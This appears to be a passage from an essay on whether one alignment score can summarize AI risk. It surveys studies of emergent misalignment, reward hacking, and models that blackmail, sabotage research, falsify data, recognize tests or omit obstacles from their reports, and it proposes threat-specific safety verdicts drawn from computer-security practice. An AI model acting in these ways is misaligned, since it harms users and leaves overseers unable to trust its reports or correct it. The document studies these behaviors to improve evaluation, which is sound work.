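These percentages are inflated because the score includes the measures it is meant to summarize. Even if the measures were uncorrelated, the score would account for 25% of their variance. A harder test is to leave one threat out and predict it from the average of the other three, which accounts for 3r² / (1 + 2r) of the omitted threat's variance.

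| Correlation between each pair | Variance carried by one score | Variance of one threat predicted from the other three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 47.5% | 17% |
| 0.54 | 65.5% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 92.5% | 87% |

With n measures instead of four, the share becomes (1 + (n − 1)r) / n, which falls toward r as the list of threats grows. So a single score does worse on a long list than on a short one, even if the correlations are the same.

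### Correlations across 24 models

The best evidence for a single score comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 models from nine developers on 37 behaviors. Some concern misuse, such as refusing dangerous requests and resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Others concern unprompted misbehavior, such as sycophancy, strategic deception and long-term sabotage. The 904 scenarios put models under pressure, often over several turns. In one, a user defends a flawed business plan by claiming experience at a startup accelerator, and the model passes if it sticks to its criticism.

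About 95% of the correlations between behaviors were positive, and the average was 0.54. The best single score accounted for 60.2% of the variance, while the next best pattern accounted for only 7.8%. If all 37 measures had correlated equally at 0.54, the best single score would have accounted for 55%. The actual figure is a little higher because the score gives more weight to the behaviors that correlate most. Petrova and Burden compare the result to the general factor in human intelligence tests and suggest that a few well-chosen behaviors might eventually stand in for the rest.

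That seems premature. Petrova and Burden had fewer models than behaviors, and models from the same developer share much of their training, so the sample is effectively smaller than 24. They also acknowledge that the pattern may reflect developers working on many behaviors at once. Closed models averaged 4.05 on a five-point scale and open ones 3.41, as one would expect if some companies put more effort into safety across the board. If effort is the common cause, the correlation may disappear when someone retrains one of these models for their own purposes.

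Capability is another likely cause of the correlations. Among the 19 models that had a capability index, the general score correlated with it at 0.72. If capability affects the behaviors only through the general factor, the average correlation among equally capable models would be about 0.36 instead of 0.54. One score would then account for 52% of the variance in four measures. This matters because people often choose between models of similar ability. It is also awkward for a safety score to track capability, which was one of Anthropic's main reasons for rating Mythos Preview as riskier than its predecessors.

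The scoring may also have increased the correlation. One AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged every conversation, so any bias toward a model's manner would have raised that model's scores on everything. The judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with human ratings, but people and the judge seldom agreed on which specific failures had occurred, which is what a threat-by-threat report needs to identify.

Sandbagging and self-preservation, two of the behaviors most relevant to catastrophe, are exceptions to the general pattern. Sandbagging was only weakly linked to the general score, partly because nearly every model scored close to the maximum. Self-preservation had a slightly negative link. Petrova and Burden suggest that it may be opposed to general alignment, but the figures show no clear relationship. Its most negative correlation with any other behavior was −0.26, and with only 24 models, correlations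 between unrelated measures will often be that far from zero by chance.

All three leading models scored lowest on robustness to adversarial attack. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which ranked first with an average of 4.66, scored 4.88 on safety but only 4.03 on robustness. A company worried about determined attackers would therefore get too favorable an impression from the average.

### Emergent misalignment

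Changing a single model and observing what else changes is more informative than comparing finished models, which can't establish that one cause affects several behaviors. Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, January 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, meaning they trained the existing model further on examples of it. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of them: it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and advocated wiping out humanity.

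Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues did not find it when they trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The educational examples also taught the models to write insecure code, so the broad change seems to depend on what the examples imply about the coder's intentions.

Later researchers produced the effect in other models with examples of bad advice on many subjects and of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Even examples that look harmless individually, such as odd aesthetic preferences, can cause it.

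Several groups have traced the effect to shared features inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and these groups found a few directions in the space of those numbers that correspond to a sort of misaligned persona. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens the persona, and researchers can strengthen or weaken it themselves by shifting the numbers along those directions. If one feature drove every kind of misbehavior, the strength of that feature might serve as an overall measure of misalignment.

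Other researchers attribute emergent misalignment to the intent that the training data implies, or to properties of the training process. Domingues and colleagues point out that each account rests on a different combination of models, data and training methods, so nobody has tested them against each other. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who propose a shared persona and observed that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tended to recommend harmful things. This suggests that a shared feature can produce different behavior depending on how a model acquired it.

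Good behavior can spread as well. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained traits such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (openness to correction) in situations from fields including health, science and education. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better answers so that they become more common. Scores improved on more than 80% of over 50 alignment benchmarks, but not on all of them. Such broad improvement would be very unlikely if the benchmarks had nothing in common.

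### Equal rates, different behavior

Much of this research doesn't bear on misuse. For example, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares models trained on insecure and secure code to subtract the damage that any fine-tuning can do, but it deliberately excludes willingness to comply with harmful requests. Domingues and colleagues tested for both misuse and other misbehavior. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and scored the resulting 104 models on eight behaviors, including dangerous help (such as help with CBRN weapons), deception, sycophancy and hallucination.

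They measured each change as a share of the room for deterioration:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model deceives in 50% of answers before training and 70% afterwards, the shift is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. The researchers left out questions from the same field as the training data, to avoid counting what the training had directly taught. They also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models barely changed.

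They then tested how well the usual measure, the share of bad answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, summarized the results. It captured the overall amount of change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but left 40.5% of the variance in the separate behaviors unexplained. Petrova and Burden's general score left a similar share unexplained, 39.8%, though the match is partly luck because the two figures come from different kinds of model and different calculations. In both cases, one score still seems useful but leaves out a lot.

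The usual measure, a score on eight questions, misses differences large enough to affect decisions. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the questions, yet their shift in discrimination was 0.18. The measure was worst at detecting changes in deception, where it explained only 28% of the variance.

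Training affected the behaviors very unequally in Gemma-4-31B, one of the eight models. Its average shift in deception was 0.425, but its shift in dangerous content was 0.032 and its shift in CBRN was zero. The increase in deception in percentage points was much smaller than 0.425 suggests, because the models already deceived in 46% to 70% of cases before training. Still, someone who tested this model only for weapons help would have found no effect from the training.

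In a rough comparison using the published averages for the eight models, shifts in CBRN help correlate at about 0.97 with shifts in other dangerous content, which also concerns misuse, but at only about 0.52 with shifts in deception. Without Ministral-3-14B, which changed far more than the others, the correlations are 0.87 and 0.35. Eight models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is what one would expect if measures correlate more strongly within a threat model than between threat models.

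CBRN help also shifted least in nearly every model, which is a reassuring sign about this sort of training. But Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and relied on AI judges. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points of capability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, possibly because the training method left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

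### Why some traits spread in training

These experiments used small sets of examples, whereas developers now shape much of a model's behavior through reinforcement learning. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for why traits become more common during such training. The framework is meant to identify which training pressures favor misaligned traits, so that developers can change those pressures instead of suppressing each symptom.

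A related approach borrows the Price equation from population genetics. In simplified form,

change in a trait ∝ covariance of the trait with reward.

Covariance is positive when answers that show the trait tend to get higher rewards than answers that don't. So a trait can spread even if the developer never rewards it, as long as it tends to accompany something the developer does reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small artificial system where reward depended on the quality of an action and the trait was merely correlated with quality. The reward function stayed the same, and only the trait's initial frequency and its correlation with quality varied. The equation matched the changes in the trait very closely.

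*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar equation to language models. If p is how often a behavior occurs, its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise or fall according to how much more or less reward the behavior earns than the alternatives. The developers fitted one constant on a single training run, then predicted gains in reward across 318 runs. Predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79. The developers could also use measurements made before training to predict whether a misbehavior would become more or less common under different reward functions.

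Suppose a model cheats on coding tests in 1% of relevant answers and helps with weapons in 1%. Training penalizes weapons help but rewards cheating because the scoring is flawed. If each training step raises the log-odds of cheating by 0.025 and lowers the log-odds of weapons help by the same amount, then after 200 steps the model cheats 60% of the time and helps with weapons 0.007% of the time. If the developer fixed the scoring but accidentally rewarded compliance with dangerous requests, weapons help could become common and cheating rare. On this account, traits rise together when the same rewards favor them, so a correlation found under one training method, and a single verdict based on it, may not hold under another.

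Reward-seeking could move many traits at once. A model might learn to work out what earns reward and then do that, whatever the task. *Physics of RL*, a post presenting a simple mathematical model, suggests that more varied training makes this more likely. A trick that works in one environment is useless in most others, but the post treats reward-seeking as a strategy that can work in all of them, so enough variety can make it dominate even if it is very rare at first. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework also predicts that, with computing power held fixed, more variety favors such strategies.

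Reward-seeking would be a common cause of different kinds of misbehavior, but it would make test results hard to interpret. A reward-seeking model might cheat wherever cheating earns reward and still refuse to help with weapons, because its training rewarded refusal. It would also try to do well on anything that looked like a graded test, so its test scores could all improve together and still be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

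### Does alignment training carry over?

If all misbehavior had one cause, fixing one kind should help with the others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that whether it helps depends on the method the developer uses. The main tests put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the bad option in 22% of runs.

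The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which it behaved well, and its rate of misbehavior on the test fell only to 15%. Examples that also explained the model's ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

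The alternative was to train the model on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face. These conversations are much less like the test, because the model has no decision to make and no tools to misuse. About 3 million tokens of advice (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model also did better in an older version of the broad audit. Answer quality mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

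Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories of AIs behaving well, also carried over to other situations. In one experiment it cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Improvements from other methods may not last. Anthropic says that in its separate work on automated alignment research, it did not test whether the improvements last through extensive training on other tasks.

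Broad training moved several measures together, as we would expect if they shared a cause. But with test-like training, one measure moved while the others lagged, so a developer who relied on that measure would have overestimated the model's alignment. The same pattern appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

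Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

One training technique can improve a model's unprompted behavior while leaving the model open to misuse. In inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has used in training Claude Opus 4.6, a developer puts an instruction such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice" before each bad training example. The model associates the bad behavior with the instruction and shows it much less often when the instruction is absent. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) explains that a user who guesses the instruction can bring the behavior back. With one version of the method, typing the instruction produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of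 the time in the cases that allowed a fair comparison.

Africa and Holmes replaced the instruction with a special token that users cannot type. This reduced the rate from 32% to 0.1% for a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice. The token failed on sycophancy and harassment. On harassment, the Qwen model scored about 50 out of 100 when a user typed the original instruction, twice its score under the older method. A fix that nearly eliminates one kind of misbehavior can therefore work less well than the older method on another.

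*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) gives a less dramatic example from OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

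Taking improper actions and failing to report obstacles are both unprompted misbehavior, so the results moved in different directions within a single threat model. Whether GPT-6.2 Astra is an improvement depends on the user. Someone who gives the model access to a company's accounts may care most about improper actions, but someone who relies on its reports without checking them may prefer the older model.

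### What a correlation leaves open

Even a perfect correlation between risks would only help to rank models. Correlation ignores the units and average level of each measure, so if every model's weapons risk tripled, its correlation with the other risks would stay the same. All the models might then be over the limit for weapons risk, including the one with the best overall score.

Before testers could use an overall score to judge whether a model is within its limit on one threat, they would have to measure that threat in many earlier models and work out how it relates to the score. Even then, the prediction would have a margin of error. Suppose testers use three threat measures to predict a fourth, the prediction puts a model one standard deviation inside its limit, and the errors follow a bell curve. If all the correlations between the four measures are 0.9, the chance that the model exceeds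 the limit is about 0.3%. If they are 0.54, the average in Petrova and Burden's study, the chance is about 9%. A developer might accept that chance for unusually flattering answers but not for excessive weapons risk.

The formula also equates test scores with the risks themselves, and a model that recognizes tests could improve on many of them together. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, which had only three days with the model, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

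Closely related tests can also be poor substitutes for one another. In July 2025, Apollo reported that its tests for the precursors of scheming had limited power to predict the results of its scheming tests. A developer hoping to replace several measures with one would therefore need to measure every threat separately to check that the correlation holds on models that weren't used to find it, and do so again after any major change in training.

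## Computer security's example: should "aligned" name its threat?

Testers who measure each threat separately still have to decide how to word the results. Computer security specialists call a system secure against an attacker who can see and do certain things, provided that its owner uses it in a certain way. AI developers could word their verdicts the same way. The main objection is that "aligned" often describes what a model is trying to do, which doesn't change with the threat. This is a good reason not to attach a threat to the word "aligned", but developers can still name the threat in a verdict about risk if they use another word, such as "acceptable".

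### One cipher, two attackers

Suppose Alice wants to tell her bank to pay someone $100, and she and the bank share a secret key of random bits. To encrypt the message with a one-time pad, she combines each of its bits with the matching bit of the key. The operation, written ⊕, gives 0 if the two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. The bank recovers the message m by applying the key k again, because (m ⊕ k) ⊕ k = m.

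An eavesdropper who sees only the encrypted message learns nothing about the amount. Joy of Cryptography's *One-Time Pad and the Provable Security Mindset* proves this. For any message m and any encrypted text c, exactly one key, k = m ⊕ c, encrypts m as c. Alice picks one of the 2ⁿ n-bit keys at random, so every encrypted text has probability 1/2ⁿ, whatever the message was. If the eavesdropper thought there was a 30% chance that the amount was 100 before seeing the encrypted text, the chance is still 30% afterwards.

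An attacker who can alter the message in transit is much more dangerous. Computers commonly store the digit 1 as 00110001 and the digit 9 as 00111001, which differ by one bit. The attacker flips that bit in the encrypted text.

| Stage | First digit of the amount |
|---|---|
| Alice's message ("1") | 00110001 |
| Key | 10110110 |
| Encrypted text | 10000111 |
| Encrypted text after the attacker flips one bit | 10001111 |
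| What the bank decrypts ("9") | 00111001 |

The bank pays $900, even though the attacker never had the key. The attacker must know where the digit is and that it is a 1. Had it been a 2, the same change would have produced a colon. But payment orders often follow a fixed format, and the attacker may be the person Alice is paying.

The proof is still correct. It applies to what the textbook calls an attack scenario, which specifies what the attacker can do and how the victim must use the cipher. If Alice breaks the rules for using the cipher by encrypting two messages with the same key, an eavesdropper can combine the encrypted texts so that the key cancels out, leaving m₁ ⊕ m₂, which often reveals both messages. Soviet spies in the United States reused some of their pads during the Second World War, and American codebreakers eventually read about 2,900 messages.

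Cryptographers also state a level of security. Many practical ciphers stretch a short key into a long one, which makes their secrecy imperfect. To measure that secrecy, cryptographers imagine a game in which the attacker submits two messages, a coin toss decides which one the victim encrypts, and the attacker guesses which it was. Against a one-time pad, the attacker is right exactly half the time. Against a practical cipher, the attacker may do slightly better, and the verdict includes a limit on how much better. The limit can depend on how heavily people use the cipher. If an attacker's advantage in telling one stretched key from random bits is at most one in a trillion, the advantage with a million stretched keys could be as high as one in a million.

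A verdict about one attacker can cover others when that attacker can do everything they can. A stricter definition of security requires that an attacker learn nothing about a target message, even if the attacker can have the victim encrypt any messages the attacker chooses and decrypt anything except the encrypted target itself. A cipher that meets this standard is also safe from an eavesdropper, who can do less. The standard also rules out the payment trick, because an attacker who could turn 100 into 900 could have the altered message decrypted, see 900 and work out the original amount.

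### The Windows 2000 certificate

In October 2002 the Windows 2000 operating system received a certificate under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Its grade was Evaluation Assurance Level 4 (EAL4), on a scale of seven levels.

The levels mainly measure how thoroughly evaluators examine a product. The Common Criteria standard (1999) describes EAL4 as "methodically designed, tested, and reviewed". At this level, evaluators study the design and part of the code, and look for weaknesses to show that the product resists attackers with "a low attack potential". EAL5 requires resistance to attackers with moderate potential, and EAL6 to attackers with high potential.

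A separate document, called a protection profile, can set out what a type of product must do and where people will use it. Windows 2000 followed the US National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999). The profile assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and aims to stop accidental or casual breaches. It is explicitly not meant to protect against determined, well-funded attackers. It also assumes that administrators are competent and honest, the machines are in controlled buildings, and every other system they communicate with is under the same management. A computer connected to the open internet did not meet these conditions.

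Microsoft wrote the third document, *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002), which defined exactly what the evaluators would check. It was more demanding than the profile in some ways. The profile lists no threats, because it derives its requirements from security policies, while Microsoft named nine. One is an impostor that imitates the system at logon to steal people's passwords. But Microsoft kept the profile's assumptions about users, administrators and networks.

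The official documents didn't describe the users consistently. NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), from the US government program that oversaw the evaluation, describes the expected setting as "a relatively benign environment". It then warns that users are not expected to be trustworthy and may try to bypass the controls, whereas the profile expects them to cooperate. A buyer would have to guess what kind of users the validators had in mind, perhaps office staff who might look at a colleague's files but wouldn't mount a serious attack.

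Most people never saw these documents. Microsoft (2002) announced the certificate in a press release that gave the grade and claimed the "broadest set of real-world scenarios" of any operating system, but did not mention the profile or its assumptions about users. In an interview published the same day, Microsoft called the certification the "highest level". *Windows 2000 gains government-based security certification* (Fontana, 2002) reported that Microsoft said the system had been "certified as secure".

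Jonathan Shapiro, a computer security researcher, complained of "grade inflation" in posts to a cryptography mailing list that November (*Windows 2000 declared secure*, 2002). He thought the Common Criteria community was so worried about making high assurance look impossibly difficult that it exaggerated what the lower levels achieved. The profile describes the risk in its intended setting as "moderate". Shapiro advised people to read this as "low", because the term dated from a time when computers were not routinely connected to the internet.

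Shapiro also doubted that the grade was valid, since the profile specified only EAL3, though he allowed that he might have misunderstood and that Microsoft's additions could explain the difference. They probably do, because the standard lets a developer add requirements to those in a profile if it identifies them, and Microsoft's document lists such additions. Shapiro considered the gap between the levels significant because evaluators actually examine the design at EAL4. But a more thorough examination did not change the assumptions about cooperative users or a closed network. An AI developer could make the same mistake by auditing a model very carefully for one easy threat and then advertising how careful the audit was.

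In *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, a reply to Shapiro's longer essay on the evaluation, Jarvis (2004) puts more of the blame on the audience, arguing that people often overstate what the Common Criteria and its grades imply about a product's security. That is true, but Microsoft promoted the certificate heavily, and its press release did little to help buyers avoid the mistake. The certificate was useful to a government office with a closed network and trusted administrators. According to Fontana, it let buyers use Windows 2000 in sensitive government systems without a special waiver from the NSA. It was much less informative for someone with a home computer on the internet.

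### A relative verdict for AI

A verdict on an AI model could take this form:

Model M, in deployment D with safeguards S, is acceptable against threat T at level e, on evidence up to date t.

The deployment includes who can use the model and what tools and permissions it has. The level is the most risk the developer accepts from that threat. The table shows the form filled in for two threats to an imaginary developer, with the kinds of evidence used in safety cases for misuse and sabotage.

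| | Misuse | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Model (M) | Version 1 | Version 1 |
| Deployment (D) | Public chat service | Coding agent inside the company, with no permission to change monitoring software |
| Safeguards (S) | Filters, account bans, and repairs within a month of a successful attack | Monitoring of every run, and human approval of changes to safety research code |
| Threat (T) | A novice with less than $30,000 seeks help with a biological weapon | The model secretly spoils research on the safety of later models |
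| Level (e) | At most five added deaths a year, in expectation | At most a 0.01% chance a year |
| Evidence up to (t) | Red-team tests to December 1, 2026 | Audits and monitoring records to December 1, 2026 |

The developer can now see which changes affect which verdict. If someone publishes a quick way around the filters, the misuse verdict needs new evidence but the sabotage verdict may not. If the company lets the model edit its own monitoring software, the sabotage verdict no longer applies, even though the public chat service hasn't changed. Retraining the model requires new evidence for both verdicts.

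A model sold in two configurations, such as OpenAI's Astra, would need two misuse verdicts, because a single level could not describe both.

Two relative verdicts do not necessarily imply a joint one. Suppose the developer uses the model to maintain the filters that stop novices. The misuse verdict depends on those filters, but the sabotage verdict covers the model only as a coding agent that a person supervises, and nobody has tested it as a maintainer of safeguards. Each verdict could be true of its own deployment even if the company could not arrange its systems to meet the conditions of both. To claim that the model is acceptable against both threats, the developer has to describe one set of deployments and safeguards and assess both threats under it.

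As in cryptography, an argument that covers a strong attacker can sometimes cover weaker ones too. Someone who steals a model's weights can do everything an ordinary user can, and can also remove the filters and retrain the model. If even the thief can't get useful help with a certain weapon, the developer doesn't need a separate argument about ordinary users seeking the same help. But this would show little about sabotage, which requires different abilities and has no outside attacker. I know of no threat to AI systems that includes all the others the way the stronger attacker in cryptography includes the eavesdropper.

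### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known argument for including the deployment in a verdict in Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They compare making a model that can't be misused to making a computer that can't be used for bad things. They think companies, researchers and policymakers have widely assumed, without stating it, that safety is a property of the model. In their view, this assumption has led to heavy spending on red teaming before release, efforts to make alignment training less brittle, and the search for an amount of training compute above which models become dangerous.

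Fraud shows why the argument is persuasive. Suppose a user asks a model for a polite email telling customers that an invoice is attached. An honest business and a criminal could send exactly the same request, because the harmful part is a malicious attachment that the model never receives. Any policy that refuses the criminal therefore also refuses the business. An email provider that scans attachments can tell them apart, so whether the model's answer leads to harm depends partly on another company's safeguard.

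The argument is weaker for other threats. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model, and sometimes in the surrounding system or the deployment. A model that never learned to design a pathogen can't design one for any user, with or without filters. The developer can express this in the relative form by writing "any deployment" under D and "none needed" under S. An unconditional verdict on one threat is then a special case, and the developer needs correspondingly strong evidence for it. Cullen's claim is about where to make improvements, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of it and still say that a safety verdict usually has to describe more than the model.

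Safety engineers in other fields already do this. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. They call this "downstream" safety and contrast it with "upstream" work on frontier AI, which typically addresses questions beyond any specific application, such as whether a model can evade human control.

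A manufacturer can limit a car to certain roads, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything people will do with it. So it is more practical to describe the deployment by the model's access and permissions than by its tasks. For example, "can send email but can't make payments" covers many uses, and the developer can enforce that limit.

Misuse is another reason to name the threat. A model that faithfully serves whoever operates it will also serve a malicious operator, so the same trait can lower one risk and raise another. Suppose operators give a model a million tasks, 100 of them malicious. A perfectly obedient model does 100 harmful things, all at its operators' request. A second model refuses 95 of the malicious tasks but misbehaves unprompted in one task in 10,000, or about 100 times, so it does about 105 harmful things in total. A company worried about its own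 agents should choose the first model, while one that sells access to strangers may prefer the second.

### What "aligned" already means

The main objection is about language. In 2018 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, proposed calling an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, which researchers often call intent alignment. He compared such an AI to a human assistant who is trying hard to help. The assistant would still count as aligned after misunderstanding an instruction or failing to foresee a side effect.

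A model's aims don't depend on which threat an evaluator has in mind. Suppose a company moves a model from a sealed test environment to a bank's servers. The model's aims stay the same, but any failure could now do far more damage. If "aligned" meant "acceptable against this threat at this level", the company would have to say that the move had made the model less aligned. It would also lose a convenient word for describing the model's aims, which are one cause of the risk. Researchers who want to know why a model sabotaged an experiment need to distinguish bad aims from weak monitoring, and a verdict that combines the two makes this harder.

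This objection succeeds. Developers should keep "aligned" for a model's aims and dispositions, and use a word like "acceptable" or "safe" for the verdict relative to a threat model. With separate words, it is clear how Mythos Preview can be both Anthropic's best-aligned model and riskier than its predecessors, as Anthropic describes it. The obedient model in the example above could be aligned with each of its operators and still pose an unacceptable risk of misuse.

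However, even on Christiano's definition, "aligned" depends on whom the model is aligned with, which the definition requires but the word alone leaves out. It also depends on the range of situations, since Mythos 5 behaved far worse in the UK test than Claude models usually do. Anthropic's August 2026 definition goes further and applies misalignment to a single computation in a given context. A careful statement about alignment would therefore be something like "in the situations tested so far, the model reliably tries to do what its developer intends". This still differs from the relative verdict because it doesn't include an attacker or a limit on damage.

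Using "safe" for the other verdict also leaves questions open. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds no consensus in practice on what makes a research topic part of AI safety. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) describes a related dispute, in which some people worried about expanding the definition of AI safety and others replied that its objectives required a broader scope. "Acceptable against" avoids some of this trouble because it makes the reader ask what the threat is and who accepted the risk.

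### Easy threats and missing threats

Another objection is that relative verdicts give developers a reason to choose easy threats. A company could announce that its model is acceptable against amateurs and never mention professionals. The Windows evaluation had some of the conditions for this. Under the US program, the developer hires and pays the testing laboratory. Science Applications International Corporation prepared Microsoft's security target, and the same company's laboratory evaluated Windows 2000 against it. Outside validators monitored the work, and nothing in the documents suggests that anyone cheated, but it is still risky to let the company under evaluation decide what counts as a pass.

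The obvious remedy is a fixed list of threats that every developer must report on, including those it has not assessed. The European code's four compulsory risks are a start. But an independent author does not guarantee a demanding list, since the NSA, not Microsoft, wrote the profile that assumed cooperative users. Shapiro noted that the agency saw no need to publish guidelines for higher-level evaluations because nobody was asking for them. Jarvis pointed out that profiles were optional and took independent groups a lot of time and effort, which helps explain why they were less widely adopted than their designers probably expected.

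The list also has to describe the attackers. If a row is labelled only "cyber offence", a developer can make it easy to pass by assuming an incompetent criminal. A more useful list would have separate rows for a novice with an ordinary account, an experienced team with a large budget, and someone who has stolen the model's weights. A developer would have to include every row, but could still release a model that failed one.

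No list can include threats nobody has thought of, and this also applies to Anthropic's eight pathways to sabotage. Cryptographers accept this limitation openly. After proving that the one-time pad is secret, Joy of Cryptography lists questions the proof doesn't address, such as how Alice can be sure she is talking to Bob, or how she can hide that they are talking at all. An AI developer could add a final row for everything else, like the one OpenAI removed from its scorecard, and either roughly estimate the remaining risk or admit that it can't.

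The older meaning of "aligned" has an advantage here. A model that tries to do what its developer wants should avoid sabotage even by routes that nobody listed, and might warn people about them. A list of blocked routes can't provide that protection. If researchers could establish a model's aims with confidence, a verdict about those aims would cover more kinds of sabotage than any number of verdicts tied to specific threats. At present, the evidence comes from a limited set of situations, some of which a model may recognize as tests. The verdict would also cover little of the misuse risk, because users can still deceive a model with good intentions.

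The Windows case also suggests that people shorten verdicts. Microsoft's documents stated the assumptions in full, but the headline left them out. A six-part verdict for an AI model would probably be shortened in the same way, so developers should write the short version themselves and name the threat in it. For Windows 2000, it could have been "resists casual snooping on a closed network". For the imaginary model, it could be "acceptable against novice weapon-makers in public chat, December 2026".
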